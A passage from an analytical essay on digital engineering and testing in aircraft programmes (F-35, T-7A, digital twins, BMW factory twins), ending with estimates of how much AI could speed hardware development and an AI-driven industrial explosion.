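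Digital design can also make late surprises look more common without adding any. Suppose an aircraft has 1,000 design problems. With physical mock-ups and flat drawings, engineers find 600 before releasing the drawings, 390 in the factory and ten serious ones in structural tests or service. With a digital mock-up, they find 950 before release, 40 in the factory and the same ten later. People outside the company hear mostly about those ten, which have gone from 2.5 per cent of the problems found after release to 20 per cent.

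Digital design could still plausibly cause some of these surprises. A company that trusts its models may order fewer early tests, start production sooner and leave itself less time to correct mistakes. It may also take on a more ambitious design because the software seems able to handle it. Boeing combined a mostly composite structure, a new electrical system and a new way of working with suppliers in the 787, and it might have been more cautious without the software. In that case, the surprises would come more from the schedule and the ambition than from inaccurate models, but this is hard to test from the public record.

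Counting famous failures can't show whether digitally designed airliners have more late problems than older ones, because there are too few new airliners. Suppose five digitally designed aircraft had 15 serious late problems between them, and five older ones had ten. Even if both groups had the same underlying rate, the digital group would have 15 or more of the 25 problems about one time in five. A fair list would also have to include aircraft that few people discuss. For example, AIN's *Dassault’s ‘digital factory’ streamlines production* (2009) reports that Dassault designed the Falcon 7X business jet without physical mock-ups.

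A better comparison would use one manufacturer's complete records of design changes. For each problem, researchers would need to know when engineers made the mistake, when someone found it and what the correction cost. They would compare how many problems per thousand new drawings were found after the first flight in aircraft designed with and without a full digital mock-up. They would have to count problems with fit, strength and wear separately, and match the aircraft by how much of the material was new and how much of the design the company had outsourced.

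Boeing's later models could provide some of this evidence. Glende writes that the teams developing the 737 Next Generation, the 757-300 and the 767-400 were free to adopt or reject the 777's methods. These aircraft combined many older parts with newly designed ones, so researchers could compare rework on digital and non-digital parts in the same factory under the same managers. However, new parts tend to cause more trouble than proven ones, so researchers would have to compare rework on the digital parts with rework on the older parts when those were new.

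Glende's comparison with the 767 suggests that the digital mock-up helped a great deal with problems of fit. Manufacturers have not published comparable records for strength and wear. Such records would support the claim that digital design leads to late problems if they showed more of them per new drawing in digitally designed aircraft than in older aircraft with equally unfamiliar materials.

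## Military aircraft programmes that planned for fewer tests

Airbus and Boeing designed their recent airliners digitally but still tested complete aircraft before airlines could fly them. US military planners have sometimes relied more on simulation, cutting flight tests and ordering production aircraft while years of testing remained. They took this risk because they expected few faults to remain after computer modelling.

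If the models are good, the air force gets its aircraft years earlier. If they miss a fault, the maker has to repair every aircraft it has already built:

aircraft to repair = aircraft built per year × years of production before the fix

If a factory builds 50 aircraft a year and corrects a fault after three years of production, it has 150 aircraft to repair. Cutting flight tests can delay the discovery of such a fault, so it is risky to cut tests and also start production before testing ends.

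### The F-35's verification plan

Lockheed Martin's F-35 is a fighter with three versions, for ordinary runways, short take-offs with vertical landings, and aircraft carriers. Development began in 2001. In late 2007 the Pentagon approved a plan that removed two test aircraft and some test flights. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Joint Strike Fighter* (2009) that the resulting test plan would verify only 17 per cent of the aircraft's capabilities through flight tests. The programme would verify the rest in laboratories, on a flying test bed for the electronics, and through expert analysis.

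The plan had a reasonable basis. The programme had spent $5 billion on laboratories and models. It had 18 laboratories, compared with nine for the F-22A and five for the F-16, and they used more of the real aircraft's components. An aircraft with 7.5 million lines of software also has many functions that engineers can reasonably test on the ground. GAO called the approach promising but unproven, because nobody had replaced so much flight testing before. The laboratories and models also needed accreditation, an official finding that they represented the aircraft well enough, and in 2011 GAO reported that only 3 of 32 were fully accredited.

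The Pentagon planned to buy aircraft quickly in the meantime. GAO's 2009 report gives these figures:

| Year | Total aircraft ordered | Flight tests completed at the time of the order |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 30 | 2% |
| 2010 | 62 | 9% |
| 2011 | 132 | 34% |
| 2012 | 241 | 62% |
| 2013 | 360 | 88% |
| 2014 | 506 | 100% |

Under this plan, a fault that engineers corrected in 2013 rather than 2010 could affect 360 aircraft instead of 62. Each year of delay affects more additional aircraft when production is growing rapidly than when it is steady.

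The programme flew far more than planned. The yearly figures in the 2009 plan add up to about 5,000 development flights by 2013, but Lockheed Martin reported more than 9,200 when this phase ended in April 2018. The Pentagon slowed its purchases, but testing slowed too, so GAO's 2012 *Joint Strike Fighter* update still showed 365 aircraft bought before the end of development flight tests, at a cost of $69 billion rather than the $57 billion in the earlier plan.

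### Cracks, a missed wire and late software

In November 2010, engineers found a crack in a test airframe of the F-35B, the vertical-landing version of the F-35, after about 1,500 simulated flight hours in a ground test meant to cover 16,000, or two lifetimes. The crack was in a bulkhead, an aluminium frame that helps carry the wing loads through the fuselage. Engineers repaired the airframe and continued, but the same bulkhead broke in September 2013 at a little over 9,000 hours. The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), later warned that some early F-35Bs might last only 2,100 hours instead of the required 8,000.

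The mistake was in the timing, because the factory was already building aircraft with the same bulkhead when this fatigue test revealed the cracks. The programme had always planned the test and had not replaced it with simulation.

The F-35C's tailhook, which has to catch a wire when the aircraft lands on a carrier, was a clearer failure of modelling. In the first trials on land in 2011, it missed the wire in all eight attempts. The hook sits unusually close behind the main wheels, which press the wire flat as they roll over it. Engineers had designed the hook using an inaccurate model of how the wire moves after the wheels pass. Lockheed Martin redesigned the hook, and the aircraft landed successfully on a carrier in November 2014.

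Software caused some of the longest delays, although it should have gained most from the laboratories. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2017) reported that problems with the software that runs the sensors and weapons had delayed testing, which could add more than $1 billion to development costs. The programme expected to need only five more months, but it based that estimate on how many test points it hoped to complete rather than on its past pace.

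In 2013 the programme estimated that retrofits to aircraft from the first ten production batches would cost about $1.7 billion, or about 3 per cent of the $57 billion in the original plan. That might be a fair price for getting fighters early, but the estimate excludes the cost of longer testing and the time aircraft spent in workshops. The Marine Corps declared its first F-35B squadron ready for combat in 2015, almost three years before development flight testing ended, although the early aircraft had limited software. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary who had earlier overseen the Pentagon's weapons purchases, called the early start of production "acquisition malpractice".

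### A simulator for the final combat trials

The F-35's final trials needed a simulator because test pilots had to fight more modern enemy aircraft and missiles than any American test range could provide. The programme wanted one in which several pilots could fly the same mission together.

Lockheed Martin began developing an F-35 simulator called the Verification Simulation. *F-35 JSF*, an annual assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), found it at "significant risk" of failing validation. In 2015 the programme switched to a government-run replacement, the Joint Simulation Environment, which the Navy built at Patuxent River in Maryland. Officials first expected it to be ready in 2017, but pilots did not finish the 64 scored trials until September 2023.

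Building the simulator was a large programming job because it had to combine the F-35's own software with models of its sensors, enemy weapons and the terrain. The engineers then had to validate it with flight data. They could fly a mission on a test range, run the same mission in the simulator, and compare results such as the distance at which the radar detected a target. If the real radar detected it at 100 km and the simulated one at 120 km, the simulated pilots would have an unfair advantage. The programme therefore needed flight tests before it could use the simulator for missions it couldn't fly. Modellers have less data to check against when the simulated enemy uses a missile that no American range has.

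The Pentagon had hoped to approve full-rate production by the end of 2019, but it waited for the trials and approved it in March 2024. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 F-35s. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* adds that the approval came during a pause of nearly a year in accepting new aircraft. An unfinished hardware and software upgrade had caused the pause.

### The T-7A trainer

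Boeing and Saab designed the T-7A, a two-seat training jet, with much newer software than Lockheed Martin had when it began the F-35. An Air Force official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Costello*) said the T-7A went "from computer screen to first flight in 36 months", with 80 per cent fewer assembly hours and half the software development time. Boeing also claimed a 75 per cent improvement in first-time quality, meaning work that did not have to be redone.

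*Digital engineering is an acquisition weapon system* (2026), a sponsored article in Defense News, mistakenly counts the 36 months from the contract award. Boeing's prototypes had already flown in December 2016, before it won the contract in September 2018. The first test aircraft built under the contract flew in June 2023, 57 months after the award.

According to DOT&E's *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*, the office will not use data from the prototypes in its final evaluation because they differ too much from the later test aircraft. Boeing could still learn from flying the prototypes, but the Air Force has to measure the later aircraft's performance separately.

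The later schedule has slipped repeatedly:

| Milestone | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of production | December 2023 | April 2026 |
| Initial service capability | 2024 | Early 2027, as estimated in 2023 |
| Decision on full-rate production | September 2025 | January 2029 |

DOT&E gives the earlier production dates as deadlines in the Air Force's schedule. MiGFlug's *T-7A Full-Rate Production Slips to 2029* (2026) gives the 2029 date, citing GAO's latest assessment.

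In 2023 GAO described the trainer as nearly ten years behind its initial estimate. The new target was 2027, so the initial estimate was about 2017, before Boeing had the contract. Digital engineering therefore can't explain most of that delay. The slip from 2024 to 2027 is a fairer measure of the delay after Boeing won the contract.

The T-7's escape system caused much of the delay. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system uses explosives to break the canopy before rockets push out the seat, and the original version could not safely eject smaller pilots. Boeing had to change it and test it with dummies on a rocket sled. By the end of the 2025 fiscal year, the Air Force had completed 17 of 22 sled tests. Breaking Defense's *Boeing backs T-7 amid stinging GAO report* (2023) notes that Boeing's 2023 schedule left no time to repeat failed tests.

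DOT&E also lists flight-control software and handling at high angles of attack among the unresolved problems. The two are connected because engineers write the software using predictions of how the aircraft will respond. If the aircraft responds differently in flight, they have to change the software and fly again. Most of the remaining government tests could still lead to such changes.

Despite this, the Air Force decided to start production in April 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the contractor expects to need five more software releases before the aircraft has a usable initial capability. The Air Force won't test the aircraft in flight together with its ground simulators until July 2027. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that most development testing is due to end in April 2028 and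 the rest in May 2029.

Programme officials replied to GAO that waiting also carries risks, because students meanwhile fly the 60-year-old T-38C. The programme is buying the T-7A in stages, with test criteria for each, and officials consider a hardware redesign unlikely. This approach is more cautious than the F-35's, since the Air Force can delay the next batch if a test goes badly.

### Which problems the models should have caught

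Digital engineering was meant to cover handling and control software. Its advocates expected engineers to find handling and software problems before flight, and the claim of halved software time referred directly to this work. Airflow simulations are also weakest at high angles of attack, so predictions for those conditions needed more flight testing than predictions for cruise.

Simulation could partly predict how the escape system would perform. A digital mock-up can show whether the seat clears the cockpit, but it is much harder to calculate how the canopy will shatter and whether a small pilot's neck will survive the ejection. The schedule, which left no time for repeated tests, and the disagreements over maintenance data were management problems.

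The T-7A programme also uses digital engineering less fully than its publicity suggests. It has a digital model, but GAO reports that it plans neither a digital twin nor a digital thread, which connects data from design, testing and use. GAO thinks these tools could reduce the risk from overlapping testing and production. Only four of the 48 programmes GAO reviewed for such practices had tested or planned to test a complete digital prototype in a simulated operating environment.

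### How much digital engineering saves

Kendall told reporters that digital engineering had been "over-hyped" but could save around 20 per cent of cost and time (Defense Writers Group, *Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall*, 2023). He said it connected models that engineers once reconciled by hand, made the move from design to manufacturing more efficient, and let government engineers see a design without waiting for documents.

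A 20 per cent saving would cut the 30-month programme in the earlier example to 24 months, making it 1.25 times as fast. Kendall called the figure a "ballpark number" and said the Air Force was still waiting for data, so it is only an experienced official's estimate. He expected the benefit to be greatest for small changes to familiar designs. He also warned that engineers might use the saved time for more design iterations, which might improve the aircraft without delivering it sooner.

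Independent researchers have not found a better number. In *A Framework for Assessing the Costs and Benefits of Digital Engineering* (2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, Whitehead, Light and colleagues explain that nobody can compare a programme with an identical one developed without digital engineering. Programmes also don't routinely separate spending on digital engineering from other costs, and many favourable studies project benefits without subtracting costs.

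RAND also surveyed industry and found that digital engineering had not yet produced notable cost savings, according to a Defense Acquisition University webinar description. A survey cannot rule out a moderate saving, especially if companies have paid for software and training but haven't reached the production stage, where they expect much of the benefit.

Even a real 20 per cent saving would be hard to detect in a single programme. GAO puts the average time for a major US weapon programme to deliver a capability at more than 12 years, so the saving would be about two and a half years. The T-7A slipped by about that much when its target moved from 2024 to 2027. Researchers would need consistent cost and time records from many comparable programmes to separate the effect of digital tools from setbacks like the problems with the T-7A's escape system.

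### The gains that defenders point to

Defenders say the T-7A's quick progress to first flight and clean assembly were real achievements. Even a Defense One (2023) article about the delays calls the speed of the prototype's development a "remarkable feat". The Mitchell Institute (2024), a think tank that supports air power, argues that digital engineering improves production quality, reduces waste and makes later upgrades easier. It also notes that many smaller suppliers and government staff still don't use the tools, so the full benefit may not have appeared yet.

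The assembly claim is plausible, because digital models had already produced parts that fit together on the 777. But the effect on total cost depends on assembly's share of it. If assembly were 10 per cent of the total, cutting its hours by 80 per cent would save at most 8 per cent. In the second half of 2024, Boeing recorded losses of about $1.4 billion on the T-7A, which it attributed mainly to higher expected production costs. Assembly could have become faster even as production costs rose, if parts from suppliers became more expensive.

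The fast first flight has a similarly limited effect on the whole schedule. If the Air Force makes the full-rate decision in January 2029, the T-7A will have taken about 15 years to reach it, counting from the start of the 36 months. Part of that time went to the competition for the contract. If older methods had taken six years to reach first flight instead of three, and the rest of the programme had taken the same time as it did, the total would have been 18 years. Halving the time to first flight would have shortened the programme by about 17 per cent.

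## Digital twins of products and factories

The Air Force's T-7A trainer has a digital model but no planned digital twin. A digital model describes a design, in this case the aircraft Boeing intends to build. A digital twin represents one particular built object, such as the third T-7A to leave the factory, and engineers keep updating it with data measured on that object.

Engineers usually analyse a nominal aircraft under average or worst-case conditions, and redo the analysis only after a major change, as Kobryn explains in *The Digital Twin Concept* (2020). For a digital twin, they analyse a single aircraft using its own repairs, damage and flying history. The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) adds that information has to flow both ways between the object and its model. Measurements update the model, and the model's predictions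 inform decisions about the object, such as when to inspect it.

Many models called digital twins don't meet this definition. Defense Advancement's *U.S. Air Force to Develop Digital Twin of F-16 Aircraft* describes a four-year project in which Wichita State University takes two F-16 fighters apart and scans them to make a 3D model. The model should help the Air Force when parts become obsolete, but it doesn't track the condition of any F-16 still flying.

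### The aircraft imagined for 2025

The US Air Force Research Laboratory began investing in digital twins of airframes around 2009, according to Kobryn, and a NASA chronology lists the term "digital twin" under a 2010 technology roadmap. *Reengineering Aircraft Structural Life Prediction Using a Digital Twin* (Tuegel, Ingraffea and colleagues, 2011) describes a scenario in which the Air Force receives a new aircraft in 2025, along with a model of that specific aircraft that includes the small flaws left by the factory.

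In their scenario, engineers "fly" the model for 1,000 hours before the real aircraft takes off. They find and correct several unexpected failures, two of which would have destroyed the aircraft. Sensors then record every real flight, and engineers use the records to forecast how much life the structure has left. *The Digital Twin Paradigm for Future NASA and U.S. Air Force Vehicles* (2012) made a similar case for NASA's vehicles. It argued that physical tests and statistics on materials would probably not be enough for lighter vehicles that had to carry higher loads for longer.

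Babish (2023), in *Digital Engineering for Improved Aircraft Structural Integrity Program Execution*, describes what the Air Force could do two years before the imagined delivery:

| Promise for 2025 | Progress |
|---|---|
| A computer capable of 10^18 operations per second | Met |
| Inspection dates based on how each aircraft has flown | Largely met, with much simpler models |
| A detailed model of each whole aircraft, down to the structure of its materials | Not in routine use |
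| Virtual flights that find the serious faults before the first real one | Not met, since the Air Force still needs most full-scale tests |

The third promise was far beyond what engineers normally do. The imagined model had a trillion degrees of freedom, the separate movements that the computer has to calculate. Babish's example of an improved model of a whole aircraft has elements one inch across. If a fighter's skins, frames and ribs had a total area of 1,000 square metres, such a model would have about 9 million degrees of freedom, roughly 100,000 times fewer than the imagined one.

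A digital twin of a whole aircraft would also need a lot of computing. Tuegel and colleagues expected that simulating one hour of flight would take an hour on one of the world's largest supercomputers. If 100 aircraft each flew 300 hours a year, the Air Force would need 30,000 hours of computing, or more than three such machines running all year, just to simulate flights that had already happened. Engineers therefore build twins of a few critical places on an aircraft and use much simpler calculations.

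### From recorded loads to an inspection date

The Air Force assumes that every critical place on an aircraft already contains a small crack. Engineers calculate how many flight hours the crack would take to grow to a dangerous size, and schedule an inspection after half that time. Recorders on the aircraft store data such as its speed, altitude and accelerations. Engineers use these data to calculate the stresses at the critical place, and move the inspection earlier or later accordingly. Babish considers this tracking an example of a digital twin.

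Suppose an assumed crack would become dangerous after 6,000 hours of average flying, so the first inspection is due at 3,000 hours. One squadron puts 10 per cent more stress on its aircraft. By the earlier fatigue formula, with m = 5, each hour of its flying uses up as much life as 1.1^5, or 1.61, average hours. An aircraft that stays with this squadron is due for its first inspection at about 1,860 hours. If it moves to an average squadron after 1,000 hours, it has used 1,610 of its 3,000 average hours and can fly another 1,390, so the inspection is due at about 2,390 hours.

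According to Babish, the Air Force loses only about three aircraft per ten million flight hours to structural failure, roughly a tenth of its losses from all noncombat causes. Better tracking can therefore prevent few accidents. It is more useful for avoiding unnecessary inspections and finding the few aircraft that need to be inspected early.

### The flap of a Canadian fighter

Canada's National Research Council has built a more advanced twin and compared it with a physical test. It covers the lugs that hold a flap to the front of the wing on the CF-188, a Canadian fighter. Bombardier, Renaud and Liao (2023), in *Development and Demonstration of Damage Tolerance Airframe Digital Twin Methods and Tools*, divide the work into three phases:

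1. In the prediction phase, engineers start with a range of possible flaw sizes and calculate how far cracks would have grown under the loads so far. They simulated 5 million cracks, each from a random starting size.
2. In the inference phase, they use the result of an inspection to correct the range of crack sizes.
3. In the forecast phase, they calculate how the risk will rise with further flying, and schedule the next inspection for when the chance of failure reaches 1 in 10,000 per flight hour.

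An inspection that finds no cracks is stronger evidence against large cracks than small ones. The demonstration assumed that inspectors find half of all cracks 1.27 mm long and 90 per cent of those 3.18 mm long. If 1 per cent of lugs have a 3.18 mm crack, a clean inspection lowers the chance that a given lug has one to 0.1 per cent. For a 1.27 mm crack, the chance falls only from 1 to 0.5 per cent. Because a small crack may be missed and keep growing, the next inspection has to follow fairly soon.

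For the physical test, the researchers put a retired flap through a repeated block of loads and inspected it after every block. They found the first crack after block 38, when it was about 0.76 mm long. The calculated growth of the cracks agreed well with what they measured on the broken surfaces afterwards, though Bombardier and colleagues do not present this as a blind prediction. The inspection dates were much less certain:

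| Assumed origin of the cracks | First inspection (block) | Second inspection (block) |
|---|---|---|
| All from tiny folds left by surface treatment | 29 | 33.4 |
| 99% from folds, 1% from scratches | 19 | 26.0 |
| Half from folds, half from scratches | 13 | 16.6 |
| All from scratches | 12 | 15.1 |

The typical fold was about 0.03 mm deep and the typical scratch about 0.22 mm. Under every assumption, this flap's first inspection would have come before block 38, so all of them were safe in this case. But that inspection could come at block 12 or block 29 depending on the assumption, and assuming that only 1 per cent of cracks began at scratches moved it from block 29 to block 19. A flight recorder can't show whether a mechanic scratched the lug, so the air force would have to know more about the surface before it could safely wait until block 29.

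The loads are uncertain too. The stress in the lugs depends on the flap's angle, the aircraft's speed and several other things, and the Royal Canadian Air Force does not track that stress. Instead, it counts the flap's flight hours and applies a factor of 1.5, for which Bombardier and colleagues see no strong scientific basis. The researchers knew the loads in the demonstration because they had applied them in a laboratory. An air force would also have to forecast future loads, which the researchers did not try to do.

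### Testing the twin itself

Validating a digital twin that predicts cracks takes nearly as long as the cracks take to grow. Kobryn explains that testing on operational aircraft would have taken too long, so the US Air Force Research Laboratory applied the loads of individual flights to full-size wings, at a rate of 200 flights a week. At that rate, a crack that needs 5,000 flights to appear would still take 25 weeks. Wang, Asher and colleagues (2017) set out the plan for two fighter wings in *Airframe Digital Twin Spiral 1*, with regular inspections to update the twin. They also published baseline predictions in advance, as in a blind test.

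The National Academies point out that a digital twin needs continual validation because the object, its sensors, the model and the question engineers are asking may all change. If a mechanic replaces a strain gauge with one that reads 3 per cent low, for example, a twin with a fatigue exponent of m = 5 will calculate only 0.97^5, or 86 per cent, of the real fatigue damage. It will then schedule inspections too late, even if its software hasn't changed since it was approved.

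The Academies also criticise the lack of standards for reporting how engineers have validated such models and how confident they are in the results. People who spoke to their committee felt that publicity about digital twins exceeded the evidence of success. Their criticism is fair for airframes, where the best public results come from a few laboratory tests.

*On the Development of the Structural Digital Twin* (2024) describes a digital twin of an uncrewed aircraft that calculates crack growth from flight data as the aircraft flies, and becomes more accurate when inspectors add their findings. The researchers checked the method in flight tests. An uncrewed aircraft is a sensible place to start because a wrong prediction doesn't endanger a crew, but success there is only weak evidence that the method would work for a fighter or airliner that has to last for decades.

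Cost is another obstacle. Space War's *Creating digital twins at scale* reports that most twins are custom-made for one application, and describes a mathematical framework meant to make them practical for whole fleets of drones. A shared framework would save programming, but engineers would still need to measure each type of drone.

### Factory twins and virtual commissioning

A factory twin is a model of a particular plant, including its buildings, conveyors, robots and stock. Planners use it to try out changes while the real plant keeps running. They can also use a model for virtual commissioning, testing robot motions, control software and layout before anyone installs the equipment.

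Engineers can test the software that will run a production line before the line is built by connecting it to a simulated one. When the software sends a command, such as one to close a clamp, the simulation moves the clamp and returns the signal a real sensor would give. Engineers can then stop a conveyor, remove a part or make a sensor fail, and see whether the software responds safely. If two robots wait for each other forever, a programmer can correct the mistake at a desk instead of beside an idle production line. Until the line exists, this is ordinary simulation rather than a digital twin, because there is no physical line to measure.

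BMW uses factory twins to check that a new car will fit through an existing plant. Workers used to guide a real body along the line, often over several weekends, to see whether it hit anything. In the paint shop they sometimes had to empty and clean the dip tanks first. Now planners combine construction data with 3D scans of the plant and move a digital car through the twin. Schmerbeck reports in *BMW Group scales Virtual Factory* (2025) that the check takes three days instead of almost four weeks. BMW has twins of more than 30 production sites and planned to bring more than 40 new or updated vehicles into its plants by 2027.

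These are BMW's own figures, and the company gives no independent check of them. Cutting the check from 28 days to three makes it about nine times faster but saves only 25 days. That would be less than 5 per cent of an 18-month car programme, even if all other work had to stop during the check. BMW's other headline figure, a cut of up to 30 per cent in production planning costs, is a projection.

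BMW doesn't say how many collisions its planners missed or what they still had to adjust on the real lines. Some adjustment is hard to avoid in any plant. If a robot's base is turned 0.1 degrees from its position in the model, the end of an arm reaching 2.5 metres is off by about 4 mm. That hardly matters when the robot passes a pillar half a metre away, but it could put a bead of glue in the wrong place, so an engineer has to measure the installed robot and correct its program. Scans also go out of date when someone moves a cable or a rack, and a collision check can't show whether the welds are strong or the paint covers the inside of a door.

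### Test data for the next design

BMW's collision check replaced a fairly expensive physical trial. It worked because BMW could scan an existing factory and the question was geometric. A twin can't replace the first prototype of a new machine in the same way, because there is no machine yet to provide the data. Engineers still have to build the prototype, though they can learn more from each test by building a twin of it.

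Twins seem more valuable for the generation of aircraft that follows. Babish explains that the Air Force uses flight records from existing aircraft to set the loads a new one must withstand. This can correct designers' wrong guesses. If they assume stresses 10 per cent too low, the new aircraft will last only 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent, as long as they expect. The Air Force has also saved a lot of money by checking new structural models against measurements from earlier full-scale tests instead of repeating the tests, although finding the old data took more work than it should have.

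This works only if the new machine resembles the old one. Engineers can use ten years of records from a steel gearbox to estimate the loads on its successor, but not to predict how a plastic gear will wear under those loads. Customers may also use the new machine differently, especially if it is faster.

A large fleet of robots could collect such data quickly. If 1,000 robots each work 20 hours a day, they accumulate the 150,000 hours from the earlier reliability example in seven and a half days, while doing paid work. But a bearing that wears out after 8,000 hours still takes 400 days to fail. A company that releases a new robot every year would learn about the bearing too late for the next model, but in time for the one after it.

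## Estimating how far AI could shorten hardware development

Some forecasts of an industrial explosion depend on AI developing better robots and factories much faster than people do now, while others depend only on having a very large number of robots that are good enough. Carmakers' and aircraft makers' experience with prototypes and tests matters mostly for the first kind.

### What the forecasts assume about design

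In a Forethought research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how long robots would take to double in number once AI can control them as well as people control their bodies. One estimate is based on American manufacturers, which in 2022 added about half as much value as their buildings and machines were worth. At that rate, factories that made only more factories would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that time by a factor of two to four.

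The other estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. It works day and night and is twice as productive as an average labourer, so its work is worth about $240,000 a year and it pays for itself in five months. But today's robot prices cover only part of the cost of new factories, and building those factories within weeks would be extremely expensive, which raises the estimate to one or two years. Savings on human engineers and managers bring it back down to about one year.

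Both estimates are rough and assume today's physical technology. One line of the note puts the first doublings at "a few years". The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years.

Better technology comes in at the next step. If robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles. Using data on how costs fell in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before this happens. The figure for the whole economy is three, which would give the following schedule if the first doubling takes a year:

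| Doublings | Time for each (months) | Time engineers have to halve the cost (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 12 | 36 |
| 4 to 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 7 to 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 to 12 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

After a little over five and a half years there would be about 4,000 times as many robots. But engineers would have to halve the cost of robots and robot factories in three years the first time and in four and a half months the fourth time. The data behind the forecast relate cost to the amount produced or to research spending, not to time. They mostly come from industries whose output took years to double, so they can't show whether costs would fall as far per doubling if output doubled every six weeks. Engineers would have many more robots to learn from, but a bearing would still take just as long to wear out.

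*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) avoids much of this problem by assuming no new technology. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He models an economy in which robots and computer chips replace human workers, and calculates how fast it could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Growth would start more slowly, because today's economy makes few machine tools and hardly any suitable robots. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

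In an online comment, Binder says he assumes that the research and development for AI and robotic workers is already complete. That work still has to be done, but he considers it a fairly small step. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. He expects engineers to deploy many kinds of robot, see where they fail and improve them during a build-out that would take several years anyway, so the designs wouldn't have to be right the first time.

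*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also expects a relatively gradual start, because humans would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots.

The speed of hardware development therefore affects the two forecasts differently. If developing a good robot takes three years longer than Binder assumes, his explosion starts up to three years later but doubles just as fast. If engineers can't halve costs every few months, the acceleration that Forethought expects levels off, and robots might go on doubling every year or every six months, which would still be very fast growth.

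### The sceptics' argument

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* makes the most detailed case that physical experiments would hold robots back, starting with software. Researchers need only computers to test whether an AI has become better at research, but to test whether a new program controls robots better, they have to run it on real robots, which is slower and more expensive. AI could reduce this problem by building better simulated worlds for robots to train in.

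Even with perfect training, robots would still be limited by their bodies. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while two robot hands mentioned in the article have 17 and 94 sensors. An average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand. The hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 could carry 9 kg, and the Shadow hand, which its maker calls the most advanced in the world, only 4 kg.

To show what better bodies would require, the article describes projects funded by ARIA, a British research agency. Several groups are developing skins that sense force, others are making artificial muscles from soft materials, and others want to replace gearboxes with arrangements of magnets. Many of these projects need new materials. AI can suggest materials and decide where to put the sensors, but it needs experimental data to do either well, and simulation is a poor substitute for testing an artificial skin through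 a month of heavy use. AI would therefore reduce the number of prototype cycles without eliminating them, and the time needed to build and test prototypes would limit how fast development could go.

The argument about materials fits the experience of aircraft makers, who still can't calculate the strength of a new composite reliably enough to skip coupon tests. The argument about hands is weaker. Binder points out that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. One reader of the article also objects that people learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, so a very capable AI should be able to as well.

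The article is probably right that existing hardware could not do every human task, but early growth may not require it to. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The explosion could therefore start several years before artificial muscles arrive.

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, makes a similar argument about airliners. AI can help design a better wing, but the manufacturer still has to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests and convince regulators. Meyer, in *AI accelerating scientific discovery*, gives the example of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that attempted to make 58 materials in 17 days. Its furnaces take as long as any others. Adding more would let the lab try more materials, but it wouldn't shorten the wait to learn whether a particular one had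 worked.

Delays in production are easier to get around than delays in learning. In the comments on the Forethought note, a reader objected that a new mine takes about 1.8 years of planning and permits and 2.6 years of construction, after more than a decade of exploration and studies. One of Forethought's researchers replied that even if a mine took three years to build, the number of robots could still double every year, as long as they built eight times as much mining capacity in each three-year period as in the one before. Building more mines at once works because people already know how to build them, but running more fatigue tests at once doesn't make the results arrive sooner. A company that starts eight three-year tests gets all eight results at the end of the third year, and until then its engineers have to design the next machine without them.

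### A 60-month programme

The effect of faster design on a whole programme depends on how long everything else takes. If no phases overlap,

speed-up = (D + B + T) / (D/d + B/b + T/t)

where D, B and T are the months spent on design, building and testing, and d, b and t are the factors by which each gets faster. Computer scientists use the same reasoning, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

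A hypothetical programme spends 24 months on design and analysis, 18 on building and 18 on testing. For comparison, the Boeing 777 took about 55 months from launch to first delivery. Boeing spent two years on design and nearly a year on flight tests, which leaves about 20 months for building and ground tests. The comparison is rough because these phases overlapped.

| Change | Invented programme (months) | Speed-up | 777, with 24, 20 and 11 months | Speed-up |
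|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 1 | 55 | 1 |
| Design ten times faster | 38.4 | 1.6 | 33.4 | 1.6 |
| Building three times faster as well | 26.4 | 2.3 | 20.1 | 2.7 |
| Testing time halved as well | 17.4 | 3.4 | 14.6 | 3.8 |

A tool that makes design ten times faster shortens the hypothetical programme by 21.6 months. Making design instantaneous would save only another 2.4 months. After all three changes, testing takes up 9 of the remaining 17.4 months, so further savings depend mostly on shortening the tests.

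The factors for building and testing are optimistic but not absurd. A workshop that runs one eight-hour shift a day could build parts three times as fast if robots worked around the clock, its suppliers did the same, and its furnaces weren't already running at night. Halving the test time would be harder. To halve the planned duration of the A380's fatigue test without a faster rig, IABG would have had to eliminate nearly all the inspections and other stops.

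The period in which AI speeds up only design may also be short. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that most of a researcher's tasks aren't pure reasoning, so AI that can do the whole job will also be able to do most other jobs. If so, robots may build parts and run test rigs soon after AI can replace the designers, and the lower rows of the table would be the better guide.

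To halve costs every 4.5 months, the rate in Forethought's acceleration, companies would not have to finish a whole programme in that time, because they can run several at once and improve how they make existing designs. But if every programme takes 17.4 months and a new one starts every 4.5, engineers have to begin each robot before they have finished the previous three. They would repeat any mistake that only the final tests of those three robots could reveal.

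### Fewer cycles or faster ones

The 60 months may contain several prototype cycles. Suppose there are three equal ones, each with 8 months of design, 6 of building and 6 of testing. Removing a cycle then helps about as much as making design ten times faster:

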